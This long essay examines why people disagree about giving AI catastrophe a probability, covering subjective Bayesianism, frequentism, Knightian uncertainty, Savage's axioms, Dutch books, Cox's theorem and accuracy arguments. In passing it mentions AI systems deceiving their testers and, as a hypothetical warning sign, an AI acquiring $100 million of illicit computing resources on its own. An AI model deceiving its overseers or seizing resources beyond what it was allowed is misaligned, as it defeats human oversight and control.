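# Degrees of belief, frequencies and Knightian uncertainty: why people disagree about giving AI catastrophe a probability

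## What it means to give a one-off event a probability

The sentence "there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century" gives a probability to something that has never happened and would happen at most once. Researchers, company heads and bloggers publish such estimates, which people in the AI industry call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Other people, some just as expert, think such a number means nothing or that nobody can justify one. The two groups disagree partly about AI and partly about what a probability is, which is a much older question.

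Three people might interpret a 10% probability of AI catastrophe differently. One takes it as a report of how strongly the speaker believes a catastrophe will happen. Another asks what trials the 10% refers to, since a percentage is a share of something and nobody has many centuries with advanced AI to count. The third says that the future of AI is uncertain rather than risky. On this view, a situation is risky only if people can work out the odds, as they can for a roulette wheel, and the future of AI has no odds to work out.

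People reacted in much these ways in the autumn of 2026. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported a rise in questions about p(doom) after the company's warning. The engineer Jake Gold objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came closer to the listener who calls the matter uncertain. The economics writer Tim Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and then added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Scott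 Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already defended reading such a probability as a report of belief. He argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that "this scientist gives X a probability of 20%" is the same type of statement as "this scientist believes X".

Any such number needs an outcome and a date. In the running example, catastrophe means human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the deadline is the end of 2100. Without both, estimates are hard to compare, as Hubinger's figures show. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, sets the "more than 10%" beside an earlier Hubinger estimate of around 80% for "existential risk from AI". The difference may reflect a change of mind, or only that the earlier estimate covered a wider outcome and had no ten-year limit. The running example is close to a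 published estimate. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years (existential catastrophe includes extinction but is broader). *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the book's numbers are not completely objective and are meant only to be of the right order of magnitude.

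### What the axioms settle

On the mathematics there is very little dispute. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets them out. No probability is below zero. The full list of possibilities has probability 1. If two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. In symbols:

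- P(A) ≥ 0
- P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the full list of possibilities
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), where A and B exclude each other

Under these rules, someone in the running example who gives catastrophe 10% must give "no catastrophe" 90%. If they put 4% on a catastrophe before 2050, they must put the other 6% on the years from 2050 to 2100. They cannot give extinction 12%, because extinction is one kind of catastrophe. Another rule says that the probability of one thing given a second is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. Suppose this person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds AI far beyond human ability this century, and that a catastrophe could come about only that way. Then their probability of catastrophe, given that someone builds it, must be 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%.

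The axioms don't determine the 10% figure. A second speaker could start from 0.001% and a third from 60%, and both would satisfy the axioms if they adjusted their other probabilities to match. The axioms fix the probability of the full list at 1 and of the impossible at 0, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them otherwise "silent" about where the numbers start.

The axioms don't specify what the numbers must measure either. If a whole loaf of bread counts as 1, every slice has a share of the mass that is zero or more, and two separate slices together have the sum of their shares. These shares satisfy all three axioms, though nobody thinks they are probabilities. The shares of white and black balls in an urn satisfy them too. A person's degrees of belief can also satisfy them, but psychologists have found that people's actual beliefs often don't, and showing that they should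 takes a further argument. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which holds that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Kolmogorov was a frequentist who complained in 1963 that the axioms had succeeded so well as pure mathematics that many mathematicians no longer cared how probability applies to anything. The statistician Andrew Gelman is less strict about interpretation. In *What is probability?* (2018), he compares probability to a line in geometry. A taut thread and the edge of a straight piece of metal are both good physical models of a line, but neither is its definition. Similarly, betting odds and long-run rates are both imperfect models of probability, because rates drift over time and the odds a person should accept depend on who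 is offering them.

If Gelman is right, nobody can win the argument about the 10% by appealing to the mathematics. The two sides would have to consider whether, in practice, a person's opinion about AI is similar enough to what the axioms describe for the number to be useful.

### Beliefs, trials and comparison cases

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who reads the sentence as a report of belief takes it to mean a credence of 0.10.

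A one-off event is one that doesn't belong to a series of similar trials from which anyone could count a rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 2020 presidential election and the assassination of John F. Kennedy as examples. Whether an event is one-off depends partly on which events count as similar, and people judge that differently. In the comments under Gelman's post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, one person asked what a frequentist should say about the chance that the next crewed flight around the moon brings everyone home alive, and what sequence of events that flight belongs to. Another suggested making a table of comparable past events, recording whether each one happened, adding columns for the features that an expert thinks matter, fitting a standard statistical model and using its prediction for the new flight. The questioner proposed the first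 flights of Apollo, Soyuz, the Space Shuttle and SpaceX's crewed craft as comparable events, but thought that choosing them was at least as subjective as anything a Bayesian does. Someone else denied that the result was frequentist, because there was no physical process that anyone could run repeatedly.

The table in that recipe is a reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new case with to get a rate. Different classes give different rates, which is a serious difficulty for the frequency view. For AI, the obvious class is past technologies. Alexander points out that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that this alone is a reason to start with a low probability. But AI seems more dangerous than a typical technology, so Alexander does not think the starting number can come from simply counting technologies.

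That starting number is a prior, the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Someone might start at 1% based on the history of technology, read about AI systems that deceived their testers, and end at 10%. The 1% is the prior relative to that evidence, and the 10% will be the prior for whatever the person reads next.

### Interpretation and method

"Bayesian" and "frequentist" each have two meanings, which causes much of the confusion about AI forecasts. The words can refer to views of what a probability is, a credence for Bayesians and a rate for frequentists. They can also refer to kinds of statistical procedure. Statisticians judge frequentist methods by how often they would err over repeated use. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of an unknown quantity, and combine it with data to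 get an updated distribution, the posterior.

The two kinds of method can give the same answer. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, takes 49 measurements with an average of 10.2 and a known standard deviation of 1, and asks for the true mean. The frequentist recipe gives 10.2 plus or minus 2/7, or roughly 9.9 to 10.5. Its usual gloss is that if someone drew samples like this forever, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. The Bayesian recipe starts with a prior distribution for the mean, centred on some value μ₀ with variance τ². The posterior is then centred on a weighted average of 10.2 and μ₀, with a weight on the data of

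τ² / (1/49 + τ²).

If the prior is very spread out, say τ = 10, that weight is about 0.9998 and μ₀ hardly matters. The interval is the same as before, but it is now interpreted as meaning that the true mean lies inside it with probability 0.95.

Kass, a professor of both statistics and machine learning, thinks statisticians don't have to adopt either interpretation. A statistician can report the Bayesian interval without saying "my personal probability is 0.95", and can give a probability to a unique event, such as the next roll of a die, without defining it by a long run of rolls. Kass cares more about whether the model's assumptions match the world, a problem both camps share. It is also the most serious problem in giving AI catastrophe a probability, because there is no agreed model to check.

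Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, go further in separating Bayesian methods from personal belief. They describe a study of how income relates to voting in each American state. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were overall but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Plots showed that the model fitted the survey data badly, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The methods were Bayesian throughout but did not include calculating the probability that any of the models was true. Gelman and Shalizi say the prior could hardly have been a statement of belief, because most statisticians are sure that their models are false. The prior serves more to keep the estimates from following every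 quirk in the data, and like any other assumption it can be tested and rejected.

Someone who accepts credences can also use frequentist techniques. The LessWrong post *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown* imagines two people who both treat their own expectations as probabilities but disagree about whether to use a frequentist technique on a project. Its author fully accepts credences and chooses techniques case by case. Gelman's later post, following the statistician Donald Rubin, describes Bayesian statistics as a way to produce inferences and frequentist statistics as a way to evaluate them, so one person can use both.

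Not every statistician accepts this. Larry Wasserman has defined Bayes as "the analysis of subjective beliefs", which ties the method to the interpretation, and Gelman flatly rejects that definition in *Against overly restrictive definitions*. Teaching can also tie the two together. The course notes *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* tell students that it makes sense to a Bayesian to discuss the probability that a hypothesis is true, but that to a frequentist the question generally makes no sense. A student could easily leave such a course convinced that "the probability of an AI catastrophe" is a meaningless phrase, even though the techniques taught don't require that belief.

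### The thesis and its rivals

Three lineages correspond to the three listeners.

The rationalist community is made up of the writers and readers around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, many of whom work on AI safety. They learned subjective Bayesianism, which holds that probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief, that must obey the axioms of probability and be revised by Bayes' theorem. The LessWrong post *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism* describes this as the claim that probabilities are in the mind and not in the world. Someone who holds this view can give an event a probability without any trials.

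Statistics and machine learning both tie probability to repetition. Statistics does this through error rates over many uses, and machine learning does it through expected loss, a model's average error over the distribution its data come from. Someone who has spent years asking "what distribution?" will also ask it about AI catastrophe, for which nobody can supply a distribution.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which has a measurable probability, from "uncertainty", which does not. An economist in this tradition can think an AI catastrophe is entirely possible and worth paying to prevent, but still decline to give it a percentage.

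The thesis to test is that training in these ideas is a root of the disagreement over stating catastrophe probabilities. If it is true, the same disagreement should arise on topics other than AI. Alexander finds it over whether Joe Biden would win the 2024 election, whether people will land on Mars before 2050, and whether AI will destroy humanity this century. A person whose objection comes from a theory of probability should object to giving a probability in all three cases, so someone who readily gives odds on the election and objects only in the case of AI has some other objection.

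A rival explanation is that people have different views of AI. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) discusses Alexander's estimates of the chance of human extinction by AI, which range from one in five to one in three with no date attached. He remarks that they make extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. Pinker's doubts are about the scenario, and his comparison is hard to reconcile with a belief that one-off events have no probabilities.

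The mathematician Timothy Gowers is harder to classify. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he repeats the calculation that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, but he also says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. So someone can use the language of credences fluently and still have no number to defend. This counts only a little against the thesis, since a pure mathematician's training in probability may consist mostly of the axioms, which leave open what the probability of a one-off event means.

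Professional incentives are the other main rival explanation for the disagreement. Wright reports the charge that warnings of doom are marketing, meant to make AI seem awesome while OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the staff are simply scared. Harford argues more generally that people often issue forecasts to win attention or build a reputation rather than to predict anything. Incentives could also affect people who refuse to give a probability. Gold argues that a stated probability implies expertise. If listeners do hear it that way, a scientist known for careful measurement has a good reason not to disclose a private estimate of 10%.

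## Probability as degree of belief

A subjective Bayesian has to explain where the 10% comes from, since people don't normally experience their beliefs as numbers. The usual answer is to infer the number from what a person would choose. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, set out this approach in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same theory at almost the same time, and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed it further in 1954.

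### From choices to numbers

Ramsey imagines a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone far off across the fields. Walking over to ask is inconvenient, so the surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making. Suppose reaching the right town is worth 100 units more to the traveller than reaching the wrong one, and the inconvenience of the longest detour worth making equals a loss of 20 units. Asking gains 100 units only if the traveller would otherwise have gone wrong, so the traveller's credence that the road is wrong is 20/100, or 0.2, and the credence that it is right is 0.8.

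This takes for granted that we know how much the traveller values each outcome. Ramsey wanted to get those values from choices too. Suppose someone would rather have a week in Rome than a week in Oslo, but doesn't mind whether a coin sends them to Rome on heads and Oslo on tails or the other way round. Their credence in heads must be 1/2, as long as they don't care about the coin for its own sake. (Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral".) Gambles on the coin then show which prizes lie halfway in value between two others, and repeating this gives a scale. After that, any credence is a ratio. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A if a proposition is true and C if it is false, their credence in the proposition is

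(value of B − value of C) / (value of A − value of C).

Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes Ramsey's theorem as somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that does without ethically neutral propositions.

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, used a simpler method based on money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a person considers $10 a fair price, whether buying or selling, their credence in the event is 0.10.

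*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, a revised edition of the 1954 book) starts from choices of every kind. Savage defines an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. For example, someone making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. They can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer or throw it away. If it is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the omelette, while breaking it into the saucer leaves a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash. To find out which of two eggs a person thinks is more likely to be good, Savage would ask them to name one and offer a dollar if it is good. He would also replace both eggs with good ones afterwards, so that only the dollar is at stake.

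In principle, the same method gives a number for AI catastrophe. Ten tosses of a coin that the person considers fair can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Suppose they would rather stake a prize on a catastrophe than on the tosses matching one of 102 listed sequences, but would choose the tosses if the list had 103. Their credence in a catastrophe is then between 102/1024 and 103/1024, or about 0.0996 and 0.1006. More tosses would narrow this range.

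Savage proved that a person's choices determine exactly one set of probabilities if they satisfy six conditions:

- P1: of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and their preferences never run in a circle.
- P2: if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, it makes no difference to the choice between them what those shared consequences are.
- P3: learning that an event has happened doesn't change which consequences the person prefers.
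- P4: which of two events the person would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
- P5: there is at least one consequence that the person prefers to another.
- P6: if the person prefers one act to another, they can divide the world into events so small that changing what either act yields on any one of them would not reverse the preference.

Someone who refuses to give a number for AI catastrophe will probably object to P1, which requires a preference or a settled indifference between any two acts, including a stake on catastrophe and a stake on 103 sequences of coin tosses. Savage considered allowing some pairs of acts to be incomparable, which would fit the feeling of indecision, but guessed that this approach would not be productive. He also admitted that nobody can say very accurately how probable they think it is that the next president will be a Democrat, although the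 postulates imply that they can. P2 is also disputed, because Daniel Ellsberg later described choices that violate it and that many thoughtful people stand by.

P6 isn't obviously a rule of rationality. In the LessWrong discussion *A Summary of Savage's Foundations for Probability*, one commenter distinguishes norms on action, such as having consistent preferences, from conditions like P6 that describe how the world is structured. It would be strange to call someone irrational because their world contained too few events. Savage's defence is that anyone can choose a suitable coin and toss it often enough, which makes P6 easy to grant but doesn't make it a norm. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in *Role of Subjective Probability Utility in Decision Making* that postulates strong enough to guarantee numerical probabilities would be very unlikely to be clearly rational as well.

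### The Dutch book

De Finetti's prices give a quicker argument that credences must obey the axioms. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. They consider $60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and also for one that pays $100 if A is false. If they buy both for $120, they lose $20 whatever happens, because exactly one ticket pays. If they had credence 0.4 in each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for $80 and collect $100. In general, someone with credences a and b in A and not-A who buys both tickets at the prices they consider fair gains 100 × (1 − a − b) dollars. A bookmaker can therefore make a sure profit by selling them both tickets if a and b add up to more than 1, or by buying both from them if the sum is less than 1.

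Breaking the other rules also leads to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 12% but catastrophe, which includes extinction, only 10%. They will buy a $100 ticket on extinction for $12 and sell one on catastrophe for $10. If there is no catastrophe, they lose $2. If there is extinction, the two payouts cancel and they still lose $2. If there is a lesser catastrophe, they lose $102. Someone whose prices obey the axioms can't be made to lose in every case. By their own probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, whereas a bet that always lost money would have a negative expected value.

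The argument assumes that a person has one fair price for each ticket. But someone unsure about AI might pay at most $5 for a ticket on catastrophe and want at least $20 to sell one, and might pay at most $80 for a ticket on no catastrophe and want at least $95 to sell one. No bookmaker can make a sure profit from them. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in at most $85 and pays out $100, and one who buys both pays at least $115 and gets back $100. So the Dutch book constrains only people who already have a single price for each ticket. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should have one for AI catastrophe.

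It also assumes that the person will take either side of a bet. Someone who prices both tickets at $40 and only buys will pay $80 and collect $100. Refusing to bet is often sensible, because the person offering the bet may know more.

De Finetti's definition also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone however much money they have. Savage objected that without this assumption, the definition works only for tiny stakes. Suppose someone owns $100, values money by its logarithm, and has a credence of 0.5 in A. The most they should pay for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true is about $38, and the least they should sell one for is about $62, but the price that matches their credence is $50. For a $1 ticket, both prices are within a fraction of a cent of 50 cents, so small stakes mostly solve this problem.

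Finally, the argument assumes that the fair price of the two tickets together is the sum of their separate fair prices. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, discusses a way of valuing bets that doesn't require this. A bet's value is its worst payoff plus each increase to the next higher payoff, with each increase multiplied by the credence that the payoff will be at least that high. For someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, either ticket alone has a worst payoff of $0 and one increase of $100, so it is worth $60. The pair always pays $100, so it is worth $100. This person will pay $60 for one ticket and then only $40 for the other, which avoids the sure loss. To rule this out, a defender of the Dutch book argument has to show that the values of separate bets should add, without assuming that probabilities do.

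### When nobody can collect

A ticket that pays $100 if humanity is extinct by the end of 2100 is worthless, because nobody would be alive to spend the payout. Someone with a credence of 1% in extinction and someone with a credence of 90% would both pay about nothing for it.

Reversing the payments helps a little. The person who expects extinction takes $100 now and repays a larger sum at the end of 2100 if people still exist. At 3% annual interest with no risk of extinction, the fair repayment after 74 years would be about $891. With a 10% chance of extinction, it would be $891/0.9, or $990. But an interest rate of 3.15% with no risk would give about the same repayment, so we could infer almost nothing about anyone's credence from the terms of the loan.

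Savage's theory has a related problem with P3. Savage describes someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replies that the real consequence is a swim with friends, not owning a bathing suit. By the same reasoning, the consequence of winning $100 is having $100 to spend, and no act can provide that in a state where everyone is dead.

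We can avoid this problem by making survival the prize. Imagine a machine that will kill everyone with probability q. A person can disable either the machine or whatever would lead AI to cause extinction, but not both. If they are indifferent when q is 0.10, their credence in extinction by AI is 0.10, provided they consider the two dangers independent and don't mind which one kills them. Nobody can run this test, but people can ask themselves what they would do. Savage thought such hypothetical questions were the right way for someone to check their own decisions for consistency. Extinction is therefore a serious problem for defining credence by actual bets, but a much smaller one for the claim that credences guide choices.

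### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability without bets or preferences. Edwin Jaynes, the physicist whose textbook influenced LessWrong, built on the result. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some information U, is a single real number, written here as Bel(A | U). The two basic assumptions are that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A:

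- Bel(not-A | U) = S(Bel(A | U))
- Bel(A and B | U) = F(Bel(B | A and U), Bel(A | U))

Cox concluded that, if S and F are reasonably well-behaved functions, we can relabel the plausibilities so that they obey the rules of probability, with F becoming multiplication and S(x) becoming 1 − x.

Halpern (1999), in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that Cox's theorem fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. Cox's proof uses the fact that "A and B and C" can be built up in two ways, which must give the same plausibility. This requirement forces F to behave like multiplication only if it holds for practically every triple of numbers, and a finite set of propositions yields too few triples.

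Halpern's technical addendum *Cox's Theorem Revisited* cites an example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which F picks the smaller of its two numbers and S(x) is 1 − x. A simple belief system of this kind gives 1 to whatever is certain, 0 to whatever is impossible and 1/2 to everything else. Extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe each get 1/2, and so does "extinction or a lesser catastrophe". Relabelling these numbers can't turn them into probabilities. If "extinction or a lesser catastrophe" is exactly as probable as extinction, the lesser catastrophe must have probability zero. All three outcomes have the same label, so all three would have probability zero, although one of them must happen. Cox's two basic assumptions allow a person to hold these beliefs and answer "maybe" to every open question, which is roughly how some people talk about AI catastrophe.

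The theorem holds under extra assumptions. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, points out that Cox had made an assumption that Halpern had said would defeat the counterexample. Halpern later withdrew the charge that the theorem is deductively unsound, but not the objection that it is unreasonable for finite domains. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Halpern's paper a refutation of Cox's theorem* thinks these corrections settled the matter. Halpern found several sets of assumptions that work, but called them all "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

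Cox's theorem shows that the case for probability needn't depend on betting, so the difficulty of collecting winnings from a bet on extinction doesn't affect it. For AI catastrophe, though, the most disputable assumption is that plausibility must be a single number, which is required before any of the mathematics begins.

### Accuracy

A more recent argument judges credences by how close they are to the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A common penalty for inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between each credence and the truth and adds up the results. Someone with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. With 0.5 in each, they would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. So they can be certain, without learning anything about A, that another pair of credences is more accurate than theirs.

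The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If we add up plain distances instead of squares, 0.6 and 0.6 score 1.0 in both cases, as do 0.5 and 0.5, and the argument fails. But under plain distance, people with coherent credences can expect a lower penalty for stating a credence they think is wrong. Someone with credence 0.1 in catastrophe expects a penalty of 0.18 for stating 0.1 and only 0.10 for stating 0. Under the Brier score, they expect 0.09 for stating 0.1 and 0.10 for stating 0. A penalty is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the axioms expects a lower penalty for those credences than for any others. As Pruss recounts, mathematicians have proved that for any continuous, strictly proper penalty, every set of credences that breaks the axioms is less accurate in every possible case than some set that obeys them.

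Pruss doubts that this will convince anyone who rejects the axioms. Strict propriety guarantees that people with coherent credences expect to do best by keeping them, and the philosopher John Norton had already complained that this unfairly favors coherence. A person who uses the alternative way of valuing bets described above can demand the same guarantee for credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Pruss proves that no penalty can provide that guarantee and also make those credences less accurate than a coherent pair in every case. The critic can therefore accept the reason for propriety and still reject the penalties that the argument needs. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments give some evidence for the axioms, but not much.

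That seems a fair verdict on the general theorem. Still, few people who hesitate to give AI catastrophe a probability want to defend credences of 0.6 and 0.6. They are more likely to object to having any precise credence, and the argument starts from precise credences.

### What coherence leaves open

Even if all these arguments succeed, they leave the starting number open, so one person can give AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and another 90%. Neither is open to a Dutch book if they give no catastrophe 99% and 10% respectively, because each person's probabilities then add up to 100%. Each also expects their own number to be more accurate than the other's. If only the credence in catastrophe is scored, the first person expects a Brier penalty of about 0.01 for their own number and 0.80 for the other's, while the second expects 0.09 and 0.88.

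Savage accepted that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence, and he suspected that part of this difference is, like taste, beyond dispute. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap hoped for a stricter logic in which the evidence itself would fix the probability. One old idea is to treat possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on how we list them. Suppose an urn contains two balls, each white or black. The chance of one of each is 1/3 if we list the possible contents (two white, two black, one of each), but 1/2 if we list the colours of the first and second ball in order. Likewise, the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 if we list "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 2/3 if we list "extinction", "lesser catastrophe" and "neither".

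Coherence doesn't determine how a person should correct inconsistent probabilities. The person in the previous section gave catastrophe a 10% chance and far-superhuman AI a 50% chance, which committed them to a 20% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds such AI. If 60% seems right for that last figure on reflection, they could raise the overall chance of catastrophe to 30%, lower the chance that anyone builds such AI to about 17%, or decide that 60% was too high after all. Savage wrote that people keep the opinions they feel sure of and give up the ones they don't, and he regretted that the theory had no good way to represent the difference between the two kinds of opinion.

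The freedom to choose one's starting beliefs makes many scientists uneasy. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Philip Dawid and Maria Carla Galavotti, who blame de Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist for giving people, including physicists and forensic scientists, the impression that "anything goes". Subjective Bayesians reply that people may start with any degrees of belief but must all update them by the same rule.

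### Learning from evidence

Bayes' theorem follows from the rule for conditional probability. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the person who went from 1% to 10% after reading about AI systems that deceived their testers, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:9, so they must think such deception 11 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose they give it a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Then

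(0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.08) = 0.0088 / 0.088 = 0.10.

Someone else may think that testers would probably find deception either way, and use 0.88 and 0.80. Starting from the same 1% prior and the same evidence, they end at 1.1%. The two people disagree only about what the evidence means.

When people do agree on that, enough evidence will usually bring them together. Suppose two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One gives the biased hypothesis 1% and the other 90%. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.5)³⁰, or about 3,700, which moves the first person to 97% and the second above 99.99%. Savage proves a general version for repeated independent observations. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum with one term for each observation, and the average term is positive if the true hypothesis and its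 rival predict different frequencies, so the ratio tends to grow exponentially with the number of observations. Evidence won't bring people together if one of them gives the truth a prior of exactly zero, or if both hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities, because the ratio is then 1.

De Finetti also showed how a subjectivist can learn from frequencies without assuming that a coin has an objective "unknown probability" of heads. The person only has to regard the order of the tosses as irrelevant, however long the series. Their credences are then the same as if the coin had a fixed rate of heads, p, and they had spread their belief over its possible values. For example, their probability of n heads in a row is the average of pⁿ over that spread. As they see more tosses, their credence in heads on the next one normally moves towards the observed rate, which is why people with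 quite different priors can end up agreeing about coins or car accidents. A one-off event has no such series, so agreement about it has to come from theories that connect it to other things we can observe.

### The argument that catastrophe probabilities are "non-canonical"

In 2026 an essayist argued that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power would lack the evidence needed to bring people with different priors to agree on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe. The essayist calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations of orbits keep correcting everyone's estimate. The essayist says the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because rival theories predict the same events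 up to now and differ only on the final outcome. Another year without a catastrophe fits these theories about equally well, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the estimate depends on the priors.

The priors then depend on the concepts a person starts with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, responded with a parable about an incoming asteroid. The essayist imagines each outlook as a programming language and uses a standard formal prior that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to state it. If the theory that ends in catastrophe is ten bits shorter than its rival in one language and ten bits longer in the other, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 for catastrophe in the first language and 1,000 to 1 against in the second. News may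 not bring the two sides closer, since a new model that finds many unknown security flaws could raise one side's estimate and lower the other's.

A critic objected with a different asteroid example, in which the intelligent inhabitants of a planet that no meteor has ever hit see a moon-sized one heading straight for them. The critic argued that it would be crazy for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable when they know enough physics to work out what will happen. The critic added that people who argue about AI appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and that there should be more than enough such facts for an ideal reasoner to settle the question.

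The essayist agreed about the meteor. The inhabitants in that example have never seen an impact, but they have seen gravity and moving bodies, and they agree on how an impact would happen. People dispute how AI would cause a catastrophe. Even a lot of data doesn't help if a theory of deceptive AI and a theory of stable institutions both predict all of it.

This reply is right about what follows if the theories make the same predictions, and Savage's second exception covers that case. But the essayist mostly assumes that they do. Theories of AI catastrophe have implications about whether training produces deceptive systems, whether people can detect them and how companies respond, and some of these implications have already been tested. The essayist concedes that the theories may differ here, but says that each side can adjust its theory until it fits. A Bayesian should count such adjustments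 against the theory. If an observation was improbable under a theory and its supporters then patched the theory to fit, the patched version had only a small share of their credence beforehand, so their overall credence in the theory should fall. The likelihood ratio is near 1 only if both sides predicted the observation about equally well in advance.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make a stated 10% meaningless. Subjective Bayesians never claimed that every reasonable person would arrive at the same figure. The argument would count equally against presenting 10% as a measurement of the world and presenting 0.01% as the obvious default.

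The essayist separately objects to vaguely defined events. No finite record could establish a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", since humanity might recover later. Extinction by the end of 2100 avoids this problem because it has a deadline.

As a remedy, the essayist suggests that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 90% agree that this event has a 40% chance of happening within five years if a catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't. If it happens, their estimates rise to about 17% and 99%. If it doesn't happen in that time, their estimates fall only to about 0.6% and 85%.

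## How the rationalist community came to state credences

The rationalist community's habit of stating credences as numbers, such as "10%", grew in stages, though the theorems about coherent belief don't require it. It started with a physicist's textbook about ideal reasoning and a series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong between 2007 and 2009.

### Jaynes's robot

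Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, circulated drafts of his textbook *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1996) for years. Cambridge University Press published it in 2003, five years after his death. It begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jewellery shop's broken window with a bag of jewels. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. This doesn't follow logically, since the man could be the owner, who was coming home from a masquerade when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and who is now rescuing his stock. Jaynes wanted exact rules for this kind of reasoning.

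Jaynes designed an imaginary robot instead of trying to describe how people think. The robot had to represent the plausibility of every proposition by a real number, adjust its judgements in the direction that common sense suggests, and reason consistently. Consistency means that every valid route leads to the same answer, that the robot ignores no relevant evidence, and that the same information always produces the same plausibilities. Using Cox's theorem, Jaynes concluded that the robot must follow the rules of probability. Jaynes (1990) adds in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases, so a one-off event needs no special treatment.

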